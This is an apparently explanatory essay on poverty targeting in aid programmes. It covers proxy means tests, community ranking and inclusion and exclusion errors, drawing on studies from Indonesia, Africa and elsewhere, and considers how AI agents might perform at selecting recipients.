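# What poverty targeting errors predict about automated selection of aid recipients

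## How aid programmes choose recipients and how their errors are counted

Poverty targeting is the practice of giving a benefit, usually cash or food, to poor households rather than to everyone. Most governments do some of it, often on a very large scale. *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers* (Hanna and Olken, 2018) reports that China's rural minimum income programme, Dibao, reached nearly 75 million people and Mexico's conditional cash transfer reached 32 million. A programme's target group is the households it intends to reach, such as the poorest 20 percent. Staff have to find these households, and in practice they miss some and give the benefit to some households outside the group.

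Governments have begun to use statistical models and AI agents for parts of the search for aid recipients. AI agents are language models that carry out multi-step tasks using documents, databases or other tools. Older methods have a long record of measured mistakes, which bears on three questions about the newer ones. How do eligibility rules fail when software applies them? Do the mistakes of successive automated checks cancel or compound? Which audits catch the households that a system wrongly selects, and those it wrongly turns away?

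### Why programmes cannot simply check incomes

In rich countries, the tax office knows what most people earn. A benefit office can therefore run a means test, which compares a household's income or assets with a limit, and often check the figures against independent records. In poorer countries, most people work in the informal sector, on small farms, as casual labourers or in undocumented firms, and the state receives no record of their pay. Hanna and Olken cite estimates by the economist Anders Jensen that 87.5 percent of employed people in Indonesia and 79 percent in Peru had incomes below the income tax threshold, which leaves them outside the government's income records. Asking applicants what they earn does not help much, because those who know the limit can report a figure below it and the office cannot disprove it.

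Programmes still use means tests where records allow. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* (Grosh, Leite and colleagues, 2022), a World Bank survey of the field, draws on a database of the selection methods of 1,985 programmes. About 40 percent of the social assistance programmes assessed households one by one. Of these, 62 percent used a means test, 31 percent a formula and 22 percent the judgement of the community (the shares overlap because many programmes combine methods). Some countries use a hybrid means test, in which officials verify the formal part of a household's income and impute the rest. Where informality is too widespread even for a hybrid, programmes use substitutes for means testing.

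The best known substitute is the proxy means test (PMT), a formula that estimates a household's consumption or income from visible traits such as roof material, assets and schooling. To build one, statisticians start with a research survey that records both consumption and the traits, in a setting where households have no strong reason to lie. They regress consumption on the traits to give each trait a weight. Enumerators then go from door to door, often to millions of homes, and record the same traits. The weights turn the answers into a score, and households below a cut-off qualify. The formulas that Hanna and Olken studied used 82 variables in Indonesia and 72 in Peru. The score is still an estimate with a wide margin of error. *Evaluating the Targeting Effectiveness of Social Transfers* (Devereux, Masset and colleagues, 2015) reviews simulations for four countries, which show that errors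 can reach about half when a PMT covers a fifth of the population.

Community-based targeting leaves the choice to local people, who rank or name the poor households among them. Neighbours know who lost a harvest or a job last month, which a list of assets doesn't show. The method suits villages better than cities, where people move often and may not know who lives next door, and it can work poorly where ethnicity or conflict divides a community. Its accuracy is also hard to judge, because villagers may mean something other than low consumption when they call a family poor. Researchers who check the selection against a consumption survey will then count a deliberate choice as a mistake.

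Other programmes select by location or by category. Geographic selection serves only certain districts, or gives poorer districts more places in the programme. Categorical selection pays everyone with an easily observed characteristic, most often age, sex or civil status. These rules cost little to administer and are hard to dispute, but they identify poor people only loosely. Devereux and colleagues cite a calculation that 78 to 80 percent of poor households in Kyrgyzstan, Niger, Panama and Yemen had no elderly member, so even a well-run old-age pension would not reach them.

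Self-selection makes the benefit unattractive to anyone with a better option. Public works schemes pay low wages for short periods, and food subsidies may cover broken rice or coarse flour. Every programme has some self-selection, whether or not its designers want it, because applying takes time and money. In the Ecuadorian Amazon, some people who wanted to enrol in the national cash transfer had to walk more than a day each way or pay up to 50 dollars for a motorboat.

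Every method of choosing recipients needs an eligibility specification, which is the full written or coded statement of who qualifies. It includes the programme's goal, a proxy that stands in for that goal, the data, the cut-off and the exceptions. Brazil's Bolsa Escola, a grant introduced in 2001 that required school attendance, aimed to help poor families with children. It used income per head as its proxy for poverty, collected data through municipal offices, set the cut-off at 90 reais and paid only for children aged 7 to 14. Errors can occur in any of these parts, and they show up differently in the statistics.

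### Counting the errors

To judge how well a programme selected recipients, researchers need a better measure of poverty than the programme had. They usually compare the list of recipients with a reference survey, an independent household survey that measures consumption in detail. Exclusion error is the share of the target group that was not selected. Inclusion error is the share of those selected who are outside the target group.

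For example, a programme might have 200 places for a population of 1,000 households, of which 200 are poor. If its formula selects 110 of the poor households, the other 90 places go to households that are not poor, and 90 poor households get nothing. If the programme doubled to 400 places, it might reach 160 of the poor households.

| | 200 places | 400 places |
|---|---|---|
| Poor households with a place | 110 | 160 |
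| Poor households without a place | 90 | 40 |
| Non-poor households with a place | 90 | 240 |
| Exclusion error | 45% | 20% |
| Inclusion error | 45% | 60% |
| Share of all non-poor households with a place | 11% | 30% |

Some researchers divide the number of non-poor recipients by all 800 non-poor households, the total in the bottom row, and call the result the inclusion error. For the same list of recipients, they would report 11 percent instead of the 45 percent that the definition above gives.

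The two errors match in the smaller programme because it has as many places as there are poor households. If *T* is the size of the target group, *N* the number of places and *H* the number of poor households with a place, then exclusion error is 1 − *H*/*T* and inclusion error is 1 − *H*/*N*, which are equal when *N* = *T*. In the larger programme, even a perfect formula would have an inclusion error of 50 percent, since only 200 poor households exist to fill 400 places. The 60 percent in the table is therefore only 10 points above the lowest possible error. In the smaller programme, the formula reaches 110 poor households, while assigning the 200 places by lottery would reach about 40.

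Mongolia also dropped a proxy means test from its Child Money Programme in 2006 and paid the grant for all children. Exclusion error fell from 21 to 8 percent and inclusion error rose from 57 to 65 percent, according to Devereux and colleagues. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a poor family than to pay a comfortable one. The development economists Giovanni Andrea Cornia and Frances Stewart argued in 1993 for weighting exclusion errors several times more heavily than inclusion errors.

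Both measures also ignore how far a household is from the cutoff. If the target group is the poorest 20 percent, paying a household at the 21st percentile counts as much as paying one at the 60th. Grosh and colleagues point out that mistakes close to the cutoff are much more frequent and matter much less, and they prefer measures that use the whole distribution of welfare. The simpler measures are still widely used, and they are adequate for comparing selection systems as long as the target group and the number of places stay the same.

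### Design, implementation and budget

A design error occurs when the rule gives the wrong answer even though everyone applies it correctly. For example, a PMT may class a family as comfortable because it lives in a solid brick house, even though its earner has just died. An implementation error occurs when someone misapplies the rule or the programme never reaches people the rule covers, for example, when an enumerator skips a hamlet, a clerk mistypes a birth date, or nobody announces the programme. A budget error occurs when the programme has too few places for its target group, so even a perfect rule would leave people out.

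How a programme is implemented can affect its errors more than how it is designed. Before Mongolia launched its PMT, analysts tested the formula and predicted an exclusion error of 42 percent and an inclusion error of 38 percent. Once the programme was running, the exclusion error was 21 percent and the inclusion error was 57 percent. Devereux and colleagues attribute the high inclusion error to serious shortcomings in implementation, and lax application seems to have let in poor and non-poor families alike. *Targeting Social Transfer Programmes* reports on a trial of three selection methods in northern Kenya, where accuracy also depended strongly on how well staff could carry out a method. In South Africa, the share of eligible children who received the Child Support Grant rose from 9 to 58 percent between 2000 and 2004, mainly because the government ran an enrolment campaign and simplified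 the application.

Errors caused by a small budget are easy to confuse with errors of selection, and the two often occur together. In Albania, 62.6 percent of the poorest fifth got nothing from the cash transfer Ndihme Ekonomika. Devereux and colleagues attribute this to a budget cut of a quarter, after which local communes had to turn eligible families away. But the cut doesn't explain all of the error, because about 10 percent of households outside the poorest fifth received the grant. There are four times as many of these households as there are in the poorest fifth, so they made up roughly half of all recipients. The effect of the budget is clearer in Ethiopia, where Grosh and colleagues cite a poverty rate of 34 percent and social assistance that covered 8 percent of the population. On those figures, even flawless selection would miss about three quarters of the poor. Neither a better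 formula nor an AI agent could reduce that part of the error.

### Wrong by the rule and wrong by the purpose

A programme can follow its selection rule exactly and still fail to reach the poor. Devereux and colleagues imagine a country that pays a pension to every citizen over 60 and to nobody else. No old person there is poor, but some younger people are. Inclusion and exclusion errors are both zero when measured against the age rule, but both are 100 percent when measured against poverty, because no recipient is poor and no poor person receives the pension.

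Real programmes fall between these extremes, but their measured errors still depend heavily on how the target group is defined. Using 2004 data on Brazil's Bolsa Escola, Grosh and colleagues found an exclusion error of 74 percent and an inclusion error of 25 percent when they counted all households below a common poverty line as the target group. When they applied the programme's own income limit and looked only at families with children of the right age, exclusion error fell to 51 percent, while inclusion error rose to 41 percent because the programme's limit was lower than the poverty line. Much of the apparent failure to reach the poor therefore reflected the programme's rules about whom to serve.

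A false denial is the rejection or removal of a household that meets the rules, and the household has grounds for appeal. A poor household with a PMT score above the cut-off has no such grounds, because the office applied the formula correctly. An audit that only checks files against the rules won't flag that refusal either. Finding it takes a reference survey or another independent check of how the household lives.

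### A fixed number of places or a threshold

Programmes also differ in how they set the cutoff. Some have a fixed number of places and fill them from the poorest score upward. Others admit everyone who scores below a threshold, however many people that is.

When the number of places is fixed, each wrong inclusion displaces someone. The 90 non-poor households in the example hold the places that the 90 missing poor households would have had, so replacing a non-poor household with a poor one reduces both errors. When eligibility depends on a threshold instead, the two errors don't necessarily fall together. A looser cut-off lowers exclusion error and usually raises inclusion error. A harsh document check may turn away many poor applicants without anyone taking their place, and the money saved goes back to the treasury.

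The same flaw in a formula can cause errors in a programme that admits everyone below a threshold but not in one with a fixed number of places. Suppose a PMT understates every household's consumption by a tenth. Under a threshold, it admits too many people. With fixed places, the same households are selected because their ranking does not change. Grosh and colleagues report a related result from a comparison of 19 prediction models on household survey data. One model used a form of quantile regression, a method that can predict a low or high point in the range of likely consumption instead of the average. On scores that combine the two errors, it was among the best models under a poverty-line threshold but among the worst with a fixed number of places. Most of the gaps between models were too small to matter in practice, but the reversal suggests that an agency buying a scoring model should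 treat good results in a threshold programme as weak evidence about a programme with a quota.

### The steps of an automated system

The formula is one step in selecting recipients. Grosh and colleagues describe a delivery chain that runs from outreach through registration, assessment and enrolment to notification and payment. An automated system splits the middle of that chain into more steps. The selection pipeline is the sequence of steps from an application or registry record to a decision to pay or refuse, and a layer is any step that can approve, reject, score or change a case. The table lists the steps of a generic pipeline, plus the notice that follows the decision, and marks where an AI agent could replace a clerk or a formula.

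| Step | What happens | What an AI agent could replace |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | A household applies, or an enumerator visits it | The clerk who asks the questions and fills in the form |
| Document reading | Staff take facts from identity papers, payslips and certificates | The clerk who reads and copies |
| Database matching | Software looks the household up in tax, land, death and benefit registers | The clerk who settles doubtful matches |
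| Scoring | A formula turns the record into a number | The formula itself, if the agent judges the whole file |
| Fraud check | A model or an inspector flags suspicious cases | The model, the inspector or both |
| Decision | An official or a fixed rule approves, refuses or asks for more evidence | The official |
| Notice | The office tells the household the result and the reasons | The clerk who writes letters and answers questions |

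Benefit agencies already use language models in some of these steps. Replacing a clerk with a model mainly changes implementation error, since the rule stays the same but the model may read a smudged birth certificate more or less reliably than a tired clerk does. Clerks' mistakes differ from office to office, but a model that misreads a certain kind of certificate will repeat the mistake wherever the agency installs it.

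Replacing the formula with an agent goes further, because it changes the rule for choosing recipients. A proxy means test is crude, but the same answers always give the same score, and anyone who has the weights can recompute it. An agent that uses the whole file might detect that a family in a brick house has lost its earner. It might also treat two identical families differently, and the agency would have no complete set of eligibility rules to check either decision against.

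Whether an error can be corrected also depends on the step at which it occurs. Later steps can correct a wrong score or a misread document if they have access to the original evidence and the power to reopen the case, but they can't help a household that gave up at intake, because it has no file.

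## Eligibility formulas tested against household surveys

Researchers have measured the scoring step more thoroughly than any other part of the process because they can test a formula without running a programme. They isolate the design error by taking a survey that records both consumption and visible traits, using the formula to identify the poor from the traits alone, and comparing the results with the consumption figures.

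### From survey to score

The research survey behind a proxy means test often covers 2,000 to 10,000 households and contains hundreds of possible traits. Statisticians keep those that predict consumption well and that an enumerator can check on the doorstep, usually between 10 and 30, according to Kidd and Wylde (2011), in *Targeting the Poorest*, a critical assessment for Australia's aid agency. They then fit an equation of this form:

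log(consumption) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (metal roof) + *b*₂ × (owns a television) + … + error

Least-squares regression chooses the weights *b* that minimize the sum of squared errors across the survey. The equation uses the logarithm of consumption because a trait tends to go with a percentage difference in consumption, such as 20% more, rather than a fixed amount. To score a new household, the agency adds up the weights for that household's traits.

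Six invented households and a single trait are enough to show what the method does.

| Household | Roof | Actual consumption per person per day | Predicted consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Thatch | $1 | $2 |
| B | Thatch | $2 | $2 |
| C | Thatch | $4 | $2 |
| D | Metal | $2 | $4 |
| E | Metal | $4 | $4 |
| F | Metal | $8 | $4 |

The regression predicts $2 for every thatched household and $4 for every metal-roofed household, the average for each roof type (calculated using logarithms of consumption). Actual consumption varies more, from $1 to $8. The formula puts household A, the poorest, at twice its real consumption and household F, the richest, at half.

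With a poverty line of $1.50, A is the only poor household, but the formula classes no household as poor. If the programme instead had one place and gave it to the household with the lowest score, A would tie with B and C and have a one in three chance of getting it.

Adding more traits breaks the ties, but the predictions still cluster closer to the mean than actual consumption does. The usual measure of fit is R-squared, the share of the variation in log consumption that the traits explain. In a least-squares regression, a household's predicted log consumption is also, on average, only R-squared times as far from the mean as its actual log consumption. With an R-squared of 0.5, the formula places the poorest households, on average, only half as far below the mean as they are. Kidd and Wylde report values of 0.37 for Indonesia's formula, 0.44 for Rwanda's, 0.56 for Bangladesh's and 0.57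 for Sri Lanka's, and a range of 0.3 to 0.6 for most others.

Predictions cluster around the average, which does the most damage when a programme uses a fixed eligibility line. If log consumption is normally distributed and R-squared is 0.5, only about 12 percent of households will have predictions below a line that 20 percent actually fall below.

### Simulated formulas

Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2018), in *A poor means test?*, tested formulas on surveys from nine countries in sub-Saharan Africa. In one test they set the poverty line so that a fifth of the population fell below it, and classed a household as poor if its predicted consumption was under the line. Development Pathways' *Poxy Means Testing* (2017), a hostile commentary by the consultant Nicholas Freeland, quotes the results from the 2016 working paper. With a standard formula, 48 percent of the households classed as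 poor were not poor, and the formula missed 81 percent of the poorest fifth. In Mali it missed all of them. Yamin (2026), in *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information*, gives lower averages from the journal version, about 37 and 72 percent.

These are the inclusion and exclusion errors defined earlier. They would be equal if the formula had classed a fifth of the population as poor, but judging by the averages, it classed only about 7 to 9 percent as poor because of the crowding. Much of the 81 percent exclusion error therefore comes from the position of the cut-off. An agency with money for a fifth of the population would continue down the ranking until it had filled its places, so it would reach more of the poor than this test suggests. Accuracy also improved when Brown and colleagues raised coverage to 40 percent of the population, although Freeland objects that practically no African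 programme is that large.

The same choice of cut-off may explain a dispute over Pakistan. The World Bank predicted that a formula for the poorest 10 percent would miss 88 percent of them. Stephen Kidd, a long-standing critic of the PMT, and his co-authors calculated 67 percent, assuming that every place is filled.

Kidd and Wylde calculated all their targeting errors that way. They used existing formulas for Bangladesh, Indonesia and Sri Lanka and built one for Rwanda. They assumed that a programme with places for 10 percent of households was aiming at the poorest 10 percent, which makes exclusion and inclusion error equal. The right-hand column below adds the error rate a lottery would produce, for comparison.

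| Share of households covered | Error of the four formulas | Error of a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64–75% | 95% |
| 10% | 57–71% | 90% |
| 15% | 52–61% | 85% |
| 20% | 44–55% | 80% |
| 30% | 35–43% | 70% |
| 40% | 27–38% | 60% |

At 10 percent coverage, the formulas find roughly three to four times as many of the target households as a lottery would, but still miss most of them. People in Mexico, Nicaragua and Peru have told researchers that the selection looked like a lottery. The formulas do better than that, but the impression is understandable when so many target households are missed.

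Errors of roughly this size are expected from a formula with an R-squared of 0.5. Assuming a bell-curve distribution, such a formula would have an error of about 43 percent at 20 percent coverage and 53 percent at 10 percent. The real formulas do somewhat worse, partly because they are least accurate among the poorest households, whose scores barely differ from one another.

Most of the wrongly selected households are not rich. In *Exclusion by design*, Kidd, Gelders and Bailey-Athias (2017) tested a Rwandan formula meant to select the poorest fifth of households and found that 75 percent of those selected were in the poorest two fifths. But they also note that the formula left out 63 percent of the poorest two fifths. With places for only a fifth of households, even a perfect formula would leave out half of the poorest two fifths, so the formula's errors account for only about 13 of the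 63 percentage points.

These simulations also understate the formula's errors because analysts usually test it on the same households they used to set the weights, so the weights fit the quirks of that sample. Kidd and colleagues point out that a test on a fresh survey, which researchers seldom run, would show larger errors.

Kidd and Wylde also tested how changing the formulas' assumptions affected who was selected. When dividing a household's consumption among its members, an analyst can count a child as a full person or as half an adult. Switching between the two hardly changed the overall error rate, but it changed the outcome for 8 to 12 percent of target households in Rwanda and Indonesia and for more than 16 percent in Bangladesh. Neither assumption is the correct one, so selection of these households depends on a choice the analyst could reasonably have made the other way.

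The two versions still made mostly the same mistakes. Among the poorest 5 percent of households in Bangladesh, both versions selected the same 20 percent and missed the same 67 percent, while only one version selected the other 13 percent. The correlation between their errors is about 0.7. An agency that used the second formula to check the first would find few of the households the first had missed.

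### Programmes in operation

Surveys of running programmes capture design, implementation and budget errors together. *Hit and Miss* (Kidd and Athias, 2020) used national surveys to examine 42 schemes in 25 countries, four of them universal and the rest based on some test of need. It measured the share of intended recipients each scheme missed, looking only within the relevant population group, such as old people for a pension aimed at the poor.

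Of 25 programmes and registries that covered less than a quarter of their category, 12 missed more than 70 percent of the intended recipients and 5 missed more than 90 percent. The universal schemes all missed fewer than 10 percent. Among schemes with a proxy means test, the share missed ranged from 46 percent for Peru's Juntos to 96 percent for Guatemala's Mi Bono Seguro. Results were also uneven under other methods. Vietnam's Poor List, which communities help to draw up, missed 49 percent, while Ethiopia's Productive Safety Net, also community-based, missed 81 percent. Brazil's Bolsa Família, with a simple means test and a quota for each municipality, missed 44 percent, the smallest share among the narrowly targeted schemes. The method a country uses is therefore a weak predictor of how well its programme will select recipients.

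Kidd and Athias call the results a mass failure of poverty targeting. Limited budgets explain some of that failure, as they partly acknowledge. They also measured what share of the poorest fifth each scheme reached, and two schemes missed 98 percent. A scheme with places for 2 percent of households would miss at least 90 percent of the poorest fifth even if it selected perfectly.

Kidd and Wylde cite an evaluation of Mexico's Oportunidades that found an exclusion error of 70 percent and an inclusion error of 36 percent. If both figures follow the definitions used here, there were about twice as many target households as recipients, and a shortage of places, rather than mistakes in selection, accounts for more than half of the households that the programme missed. A shortage of places does not explain the errors in Ecuador's Bono de Desarrollo. Kidd and colleagues report that it reached around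 a fifth of the population and still missed about 60 percent of the poorest 8 percent.

The error rate also depends on how poverty is measured. Georgia's Targeted Social Assistance missed about half of the poorest 15 percent when Kidd and colleagues ranked households by consumption, and about two thirds when they ranked the same households by income.

### Alternatives at the same budget

The World Bank has promoted the PMT widely. In the survey by Grosh and colleagues, it replies to critics that an error rate means little until it is compared with what another feasible method would do with the same money. This is a fair demand, since the universal schemes that Kidd and Athias praise have low exclusion errors because they pay nearly everyone, which costs far more.

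If a budget of $20,000 is shared equally among the same 1,000 households, of which 200 are poor, each household gets $20 and the poor receive $4,000 in total. If a formula with errors of 45 percent is used to select 200 households for $100 each, the poor receive $11,000, but 90 poor households get nothing. Which is better depends on how much weight one gives to leaving poor families without aid, and on what the formula costs to run.

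Studies that do hold the budget fixed reach different conclusions. Hanna and Olken, using data from Indonesia and Peru, found that targeted transfers could raise welfare substantially more than universal ones, because the poor received much larger payments. In Africa, Brown and colleagues found that their formulas reduced poverty on average only slightly more than an equal payment to everyone, and that a simple scorecard based on household demographics did almost as well. After they allowed for likely delays in implementing a PMT, simple payments by category lowered the poverty rate by more on average, even before counting the cost of running the PMT. One likely reason for the difference is that poverty is more widespread in the African countries, and where most people live near the poverty line, screening out the better-off frees little money for the rest.

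So the World Bank is right about the test, but the PMT doesn't always pass it.

### Better models and new kinds of data

If targeting errors arose because linear formulas are too simple, modern machine learning should have fixed them, since it can pick up combinations of traits that a weighted sum misses. Kidd and colleagues give the example of a frail old man with a university degree. A standard proxy means test scores him as better off because of his degree, although it no longer earns him anything. A flexible model can learn that a degree counts for less in old age.

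Changing the statistical model has brought modest gains. Grosh and colleagues compared 19 models and found that most differences were too small to matter in practice. Yamin's review of later work describes improvements that are often small and vary by location. Brown and colleagues found that quantile regression generally did better than ordinary regression, although its advantage may not hold in programmes with a fixed number of places.

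Yamin instead tried to improve how payments are set. Agencies usually treat predictions as exact and pay the most to households with the largest predicted shortfall below the poverty line. Some of those shortfalls are large only because the prediction is wrong. Yamin's rule uses the spread of predictions across all households to estimate how much of each shortfall is likely to be real, and discounts the uncertain ones more heavily. The money this frees goes to other households.

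In simulations on surveys from nine African countries, this rule reached about 1.8 times as many poor people as the usual one, with the same predictions and budget ceiling. Yamin also scored each approach against a policymaker who knows everyone's consumption, using a measure that penalises both remaining shortfalls and payments that lift people above the poverty line. Ordinary regression with the usual payment rule achieved 14.6 percent of the possible improvement, XGBoost, a popular machine-learning method, achieved 20.7 percent, and ordinary regression with the new payment rule achieved 24.5 percent. Changing the payment rule therefore helped more than changing the model, but still left about three quarters of the possible improvement unachieved.

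Another approach is to use different data. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Togo wanted to pay emergency cash quickly but had no register of poor households. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how the government used phone records instead. The researchers surveyed a sample of subscribers about their living standards and trained a model to predict those standards from calling patterns. They then applied the model to the other subscribers, and the programme paid those with the lowest estimates.

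Aiken and colleagues found that the phone model reduced exclusion errors by 4 to 21 percent compared with the geographic methods the government was considering, but increased them by 9 to 35 percent compared with methods that would have needed a full household register. These are relative changes, so if a register-based method missed 50 percent of the poor, the phone model would have missed between 54.5 and 67.5 percent. Phone records are a weaker guide to poverty than a PMT questionnaire, but in Togo they already existed for millions of people whom no enumerator had visited, though not for anyone without a phone.

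A later test in Sri Lanka used phone and satellite data to rank small areas rather than households. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models identified 83 percent of the poorest quarter of nearly 14,000 local divisions, compared with 45 percent for a ranking by night-time lights. The model that combined both sources identified 86 percent of the 25 poorest districts, compared with 67 percent using phone data alone and 69 percent using satellite data alone.

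But "poorest" here means lowest on an index of housing and assets from the 2012 census. When the researchers compared that index with official estimates of consumption poverty, it identified only 17 of the 25 poorest districts. A model could therefore reproduce the index perfectly and still miss about a third of them. Recall was also 4.1 percentage points higher when the researchers tested the model on randomly chosen divisions than when they held back whole districts. In the random test, the model had already learned from neighbouring divisions.

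More data can also add almost nothing if they don't distinguish people whom the existing data could not tell apart. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, used German employment records to predict which job seekers would stay unemployed for a year or more. They sorted the available information into five groups. Records of past dealings with the employment agency supplied most of the benefit, and the other four groups contributed comparatively little.

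### Errors in the survey itself

Every figure so far is based on the assumption that the reference survey is accurate, but surveys measure consumption imperfectly. People forget purchases, and their answers depend on how questions are worded. Kidd and Wylde cite Cambodia, where measured consumption per person fell from 2,262 riels in a 1993–94 survey to 1,799 in 1999, despite robust economic growth.

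Gazeaud (2020), in *A very poor means test?*, measured how errors in reported consumption affect an eligibility formula. He used an experiment in Tanzania that randomly assigned more than 4,000 households to eight versions of a consumption questionnaire, one of which was the gold standard. Earlier work had shown that richer households tend to understate their consumption by more than poorer ones, which distorts the formula's weights. With a poverty line of $1.25 a day, formulas built from the weaker questionnaires made 10 to 34 percent more targeting errors than one built from the gold standard. When Gazeaud instead defined the poor as the lowest 30 percent, the effect was small and statistically insignificant. The weaker questionnaires shifted the level of predicted consumption but left the ranking of households mostly intact, so they mainly harm programmes that use a fixed consumption threshold.

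Random mistakes in the survey have the opposite effect and make a formula look worse than it is. If a poor household reports its spending for a month that included a wedding, the survey ranks it as comfortable, and the back-test counts a formula that correctly selects it as wrong. Some of the measured error in every back-test therefore comes from the survey. No model can remove that error, and an agency that trains a model on the same survey will also reproduce the survey's systematic mistakes.

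### Accuracy, registration or more places

A planner with extra money can also register more households, or pay more of them, without changing the formula. Registration is often the main constraint. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues cite a median cost of $13 per PMT interview (in dollars adjusted for local prices) and a median registry that covers 21 percent of a country's households. Interviewing all 1,000 households in the earlier example would cost $13,000. That is 65 percent of the $20,000 in yearly transfers to 200 recipients at $100 each, although agencies usually use one survey for several years.

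Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues worked through the choice for a hypothetical programme in Ethiopia, using a 2015 survey of 4,694 households. They varied the share of households with PMT data and the share receiving $100 a year, and calculated the benefit of each combination. A budget is well divided when the last dollar does equal good in either use, which means that:

(gain from one more place) ÷ (gain from one more interview) = $100 ÷ $13 ≈ 7.7

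The planner should shift money toward places if a place brings more than about eight times the gain of an interview, and toward interviews if it brings less.

The researchers first measured success by the number of households below the poverty line that received a payment. They found that a typical programme, with data on 20 percent of households and places for 5 percent, already had the balance about right and should expand both together as its budget grew. When they instead valued a dollar more the poorer its recipient, as economists usually do, they found that the same programme should move money from places to interviews, and that a new programme should spend much of its early budget on data. A headcount undervalues the information needed to find the very poorest because it counts them the same as any other household below the line. When the researchers also let the size of the payment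 vary, the typical programme did better with fewer recipients and larger payments.

An agency therefore can't judge whether accuracy is worth paying for until it has decided what it wants to achieve. The Ethiopian results also depend on local costs and on a single survey, so other programmes may get different answers.

*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) analyses strict ranking rules, which serve the highest-priority category first, then the next, until the money runs out. People below the cut-off have no chance of being served, and as money gets tighter, the relative gap between social groups can grow without limit.

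A PMT can produce this effect among people who are equally poor. Suppose 100 families live in visibly poor houses and another 100, just as poor, live in solid ones because they lost their income recently. The formula puts 50 of the first group and 2 of the second in its lowest band, and everyone else in the next band. With 152 places, the programme covers the lowest band and gives out the other 100 places at random in the next. About 84 percent of the visibly poor families get a place, and 68 percent of the others. If the budget falls to 52 places, the figures are 50 percent and 2 percent. The cut raises the ratio between the two groups' rates from 1.2 to 25 without any change to the formula.

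Moon and Guha examine an alternative that gives each band a fixed share of the places. If 60 percent of the 52 places went to the lowest band and 40 percent to the next, about 37 percent of the visibly poor families and 15 percent of the others would get a place. Some families with the lowest scores would miss out while families with higher scores got places. This is a serious objection when scores are accurate, but it weakens when they barely separate the poorest households from the rest.

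### An AI agent with the same information

If an agency replaced the formula with an AI agent, the agent would still have only the questionnaire answers. In the six-household example, it would know that A, B and C have thatched roofs, but not that A lives on $1 and C on $4. It could give all three the same score or guess. With 30 traits, fewer households look identical, but no method that has only these answers can detect differences in consumption among households that gave the same ones.

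A linear formula may be less accurate than this limit allows, and an agent might do somewhat better. It could use general knowledge, such as what a degree is worth at age 80, that can't be learned reliably from a survey of a few thousand households. The small differences in accuracy among statistical models suggest that there is little room for improvement, but they don't prove it, because all those models were fitted to the same surveys.

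We should therefore expect an agent given only the traits in a PMT to make about as many selection errors as a good statistical model, and large improvements to come only from new information. Much of the information a PMT leaves out is easy to identify. Many questionnaires ask whether a family owns animals but not how many, or whether it has a television but not whether the set works. An agent could ask follow-up questions at low cost, or read a case note about a death in the family. If accuracy then improved, an agency would still need to know whether the gain came from the agent's judgement or from the extra questions, because it could add those questions to an ordinary formula.

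A fair test would give an agent and the best available statistical model the same coded answers for the same households, have each fill the same number of places, and compare their selections with measured consumption. The households should come from a survey that could not have been in the agent's training data, which rules out many public datasets. If the agent's exclusion error at 20 percent coverage were ten percentage points lower than the model's in several countries, the first half of the prediction would be wrong. The second half would be doubtful if agents that were also told about recent shocks and the condition of assets did no better than agents that were not.

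## Randomised comparisons of formulas and community selection

A back-test measures how closely a formula matches a consumption survey, but it can't show whether neighbours would have chosen better or would accept the result. To find that out, researchers need real programmes that select people by different methods in comparable places. Experiments in Indonesia and Niger did this by assigning the methods to villages at random.

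### Three methods in 640 Indonesian villages

Indonesia's emergency cash transfer of 2005 went to about 19 million households. Neighbourhood leaders helped list candidates, and government enumerators then applied a proxy means test (PMT) to the listed households. The World Bank estimated that 45 percent of the money went to households that were not poor and that 47 percent of poor households got nothing. Protests followed, and more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part.

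*Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012), a study conducted with the national statistics bureau, then compared selection methods in 640 villages, using one neighbourhood of about 54 households in each. Recipients got a single payment of 30,000 rupiah (about $3), a little more than a labourer's daily wage. The government fixed the number of recipients in advance, at about 30 percent of households on average, and the researchers assigned each neighbourhood to one of three methods.

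In 209 neighbourhoods, enumerators visited every household and recorded 49 traits for a proxy means test (PMT). The formula had separate weights for each district and an average R-squared of 0.48, which is typical for a PMT. The households with the lowest scores got the money.

In 214 neighbourhoods, residents met to rank every household from poorest to best-off. A facilitator hung a string across the room to represent this range and held up cards with the households' names in random order. The residents agreed where on the string each card belonged. The meetings took 1.7 hours on average, and 45 percent of households attended. Nobody in the room knew how many aid places there were, and the facilitator promised that the government would not interfere with the ranking.

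The other 217 neighbourhoods used a hybrid of the two methods. Residents held the same meeting, but the facilitator told them at the start that enumerators would check the households ranked poorest. The enumerators visited 1.5 times as many households as there were places, and the PMT chose the recipients from among them. In a neighbourhood with 16 places, for example, they would visit the 24 households that residents had ranked poorest. The 25th household had no chance of a place, however low its PMT score would have been. The PMT could also exclude the household that residents had ranked poorest of all.

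### A small difference in accuracy

Before the selection began, a survey firm measured consumption in about 5,750 households. Alatas and colleagues counted a household as misclassified if it lived on less than about $2 per person per day, adjusted for local prices, and got nothing, or if it lived on more and was paid. The PMT misclassified 30 percent of all households, and the community and hybrid methods each misclassified 33 percent, a difference that is significant only at the 10 percent level. A lottery for the same places would have misclassified about 44 percent.

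These rates look low because they divide the mistakes by all households, including the many comfortable ones that no method selected. Across the three methods together, exclusion error was 53 percent and inclusion error was about 43 percent. (Alatas and colleagues give 20 percent for the latter because they divide by all non-poor households.)

The methods differed mostly near the poverty line. The community method was 6.7 percentage points more likely than the PMT to pay a household in the lower half of the non-poor, but it was not significantly more likely to pay a rich one. Among the very poorest, roughly the bottom sixth of the sample, the PMT missed 48 percent. The estimates for the other two methods were about one percentage point lower, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

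The choice of method would therefore make little difference to the poverty rate. Alatas and colleagues simulated a transfer of 100,000 rupiah a month, the amount the national programme had paid. In the simulation, the poverty rate fell from 33.9 percent to 31.5 percent under the PMT and to 32.0 percent under either alternative. At a lower poverty line, the community method reduced poverty slightly more than the other two. None of the differences between methods is statistically significant.

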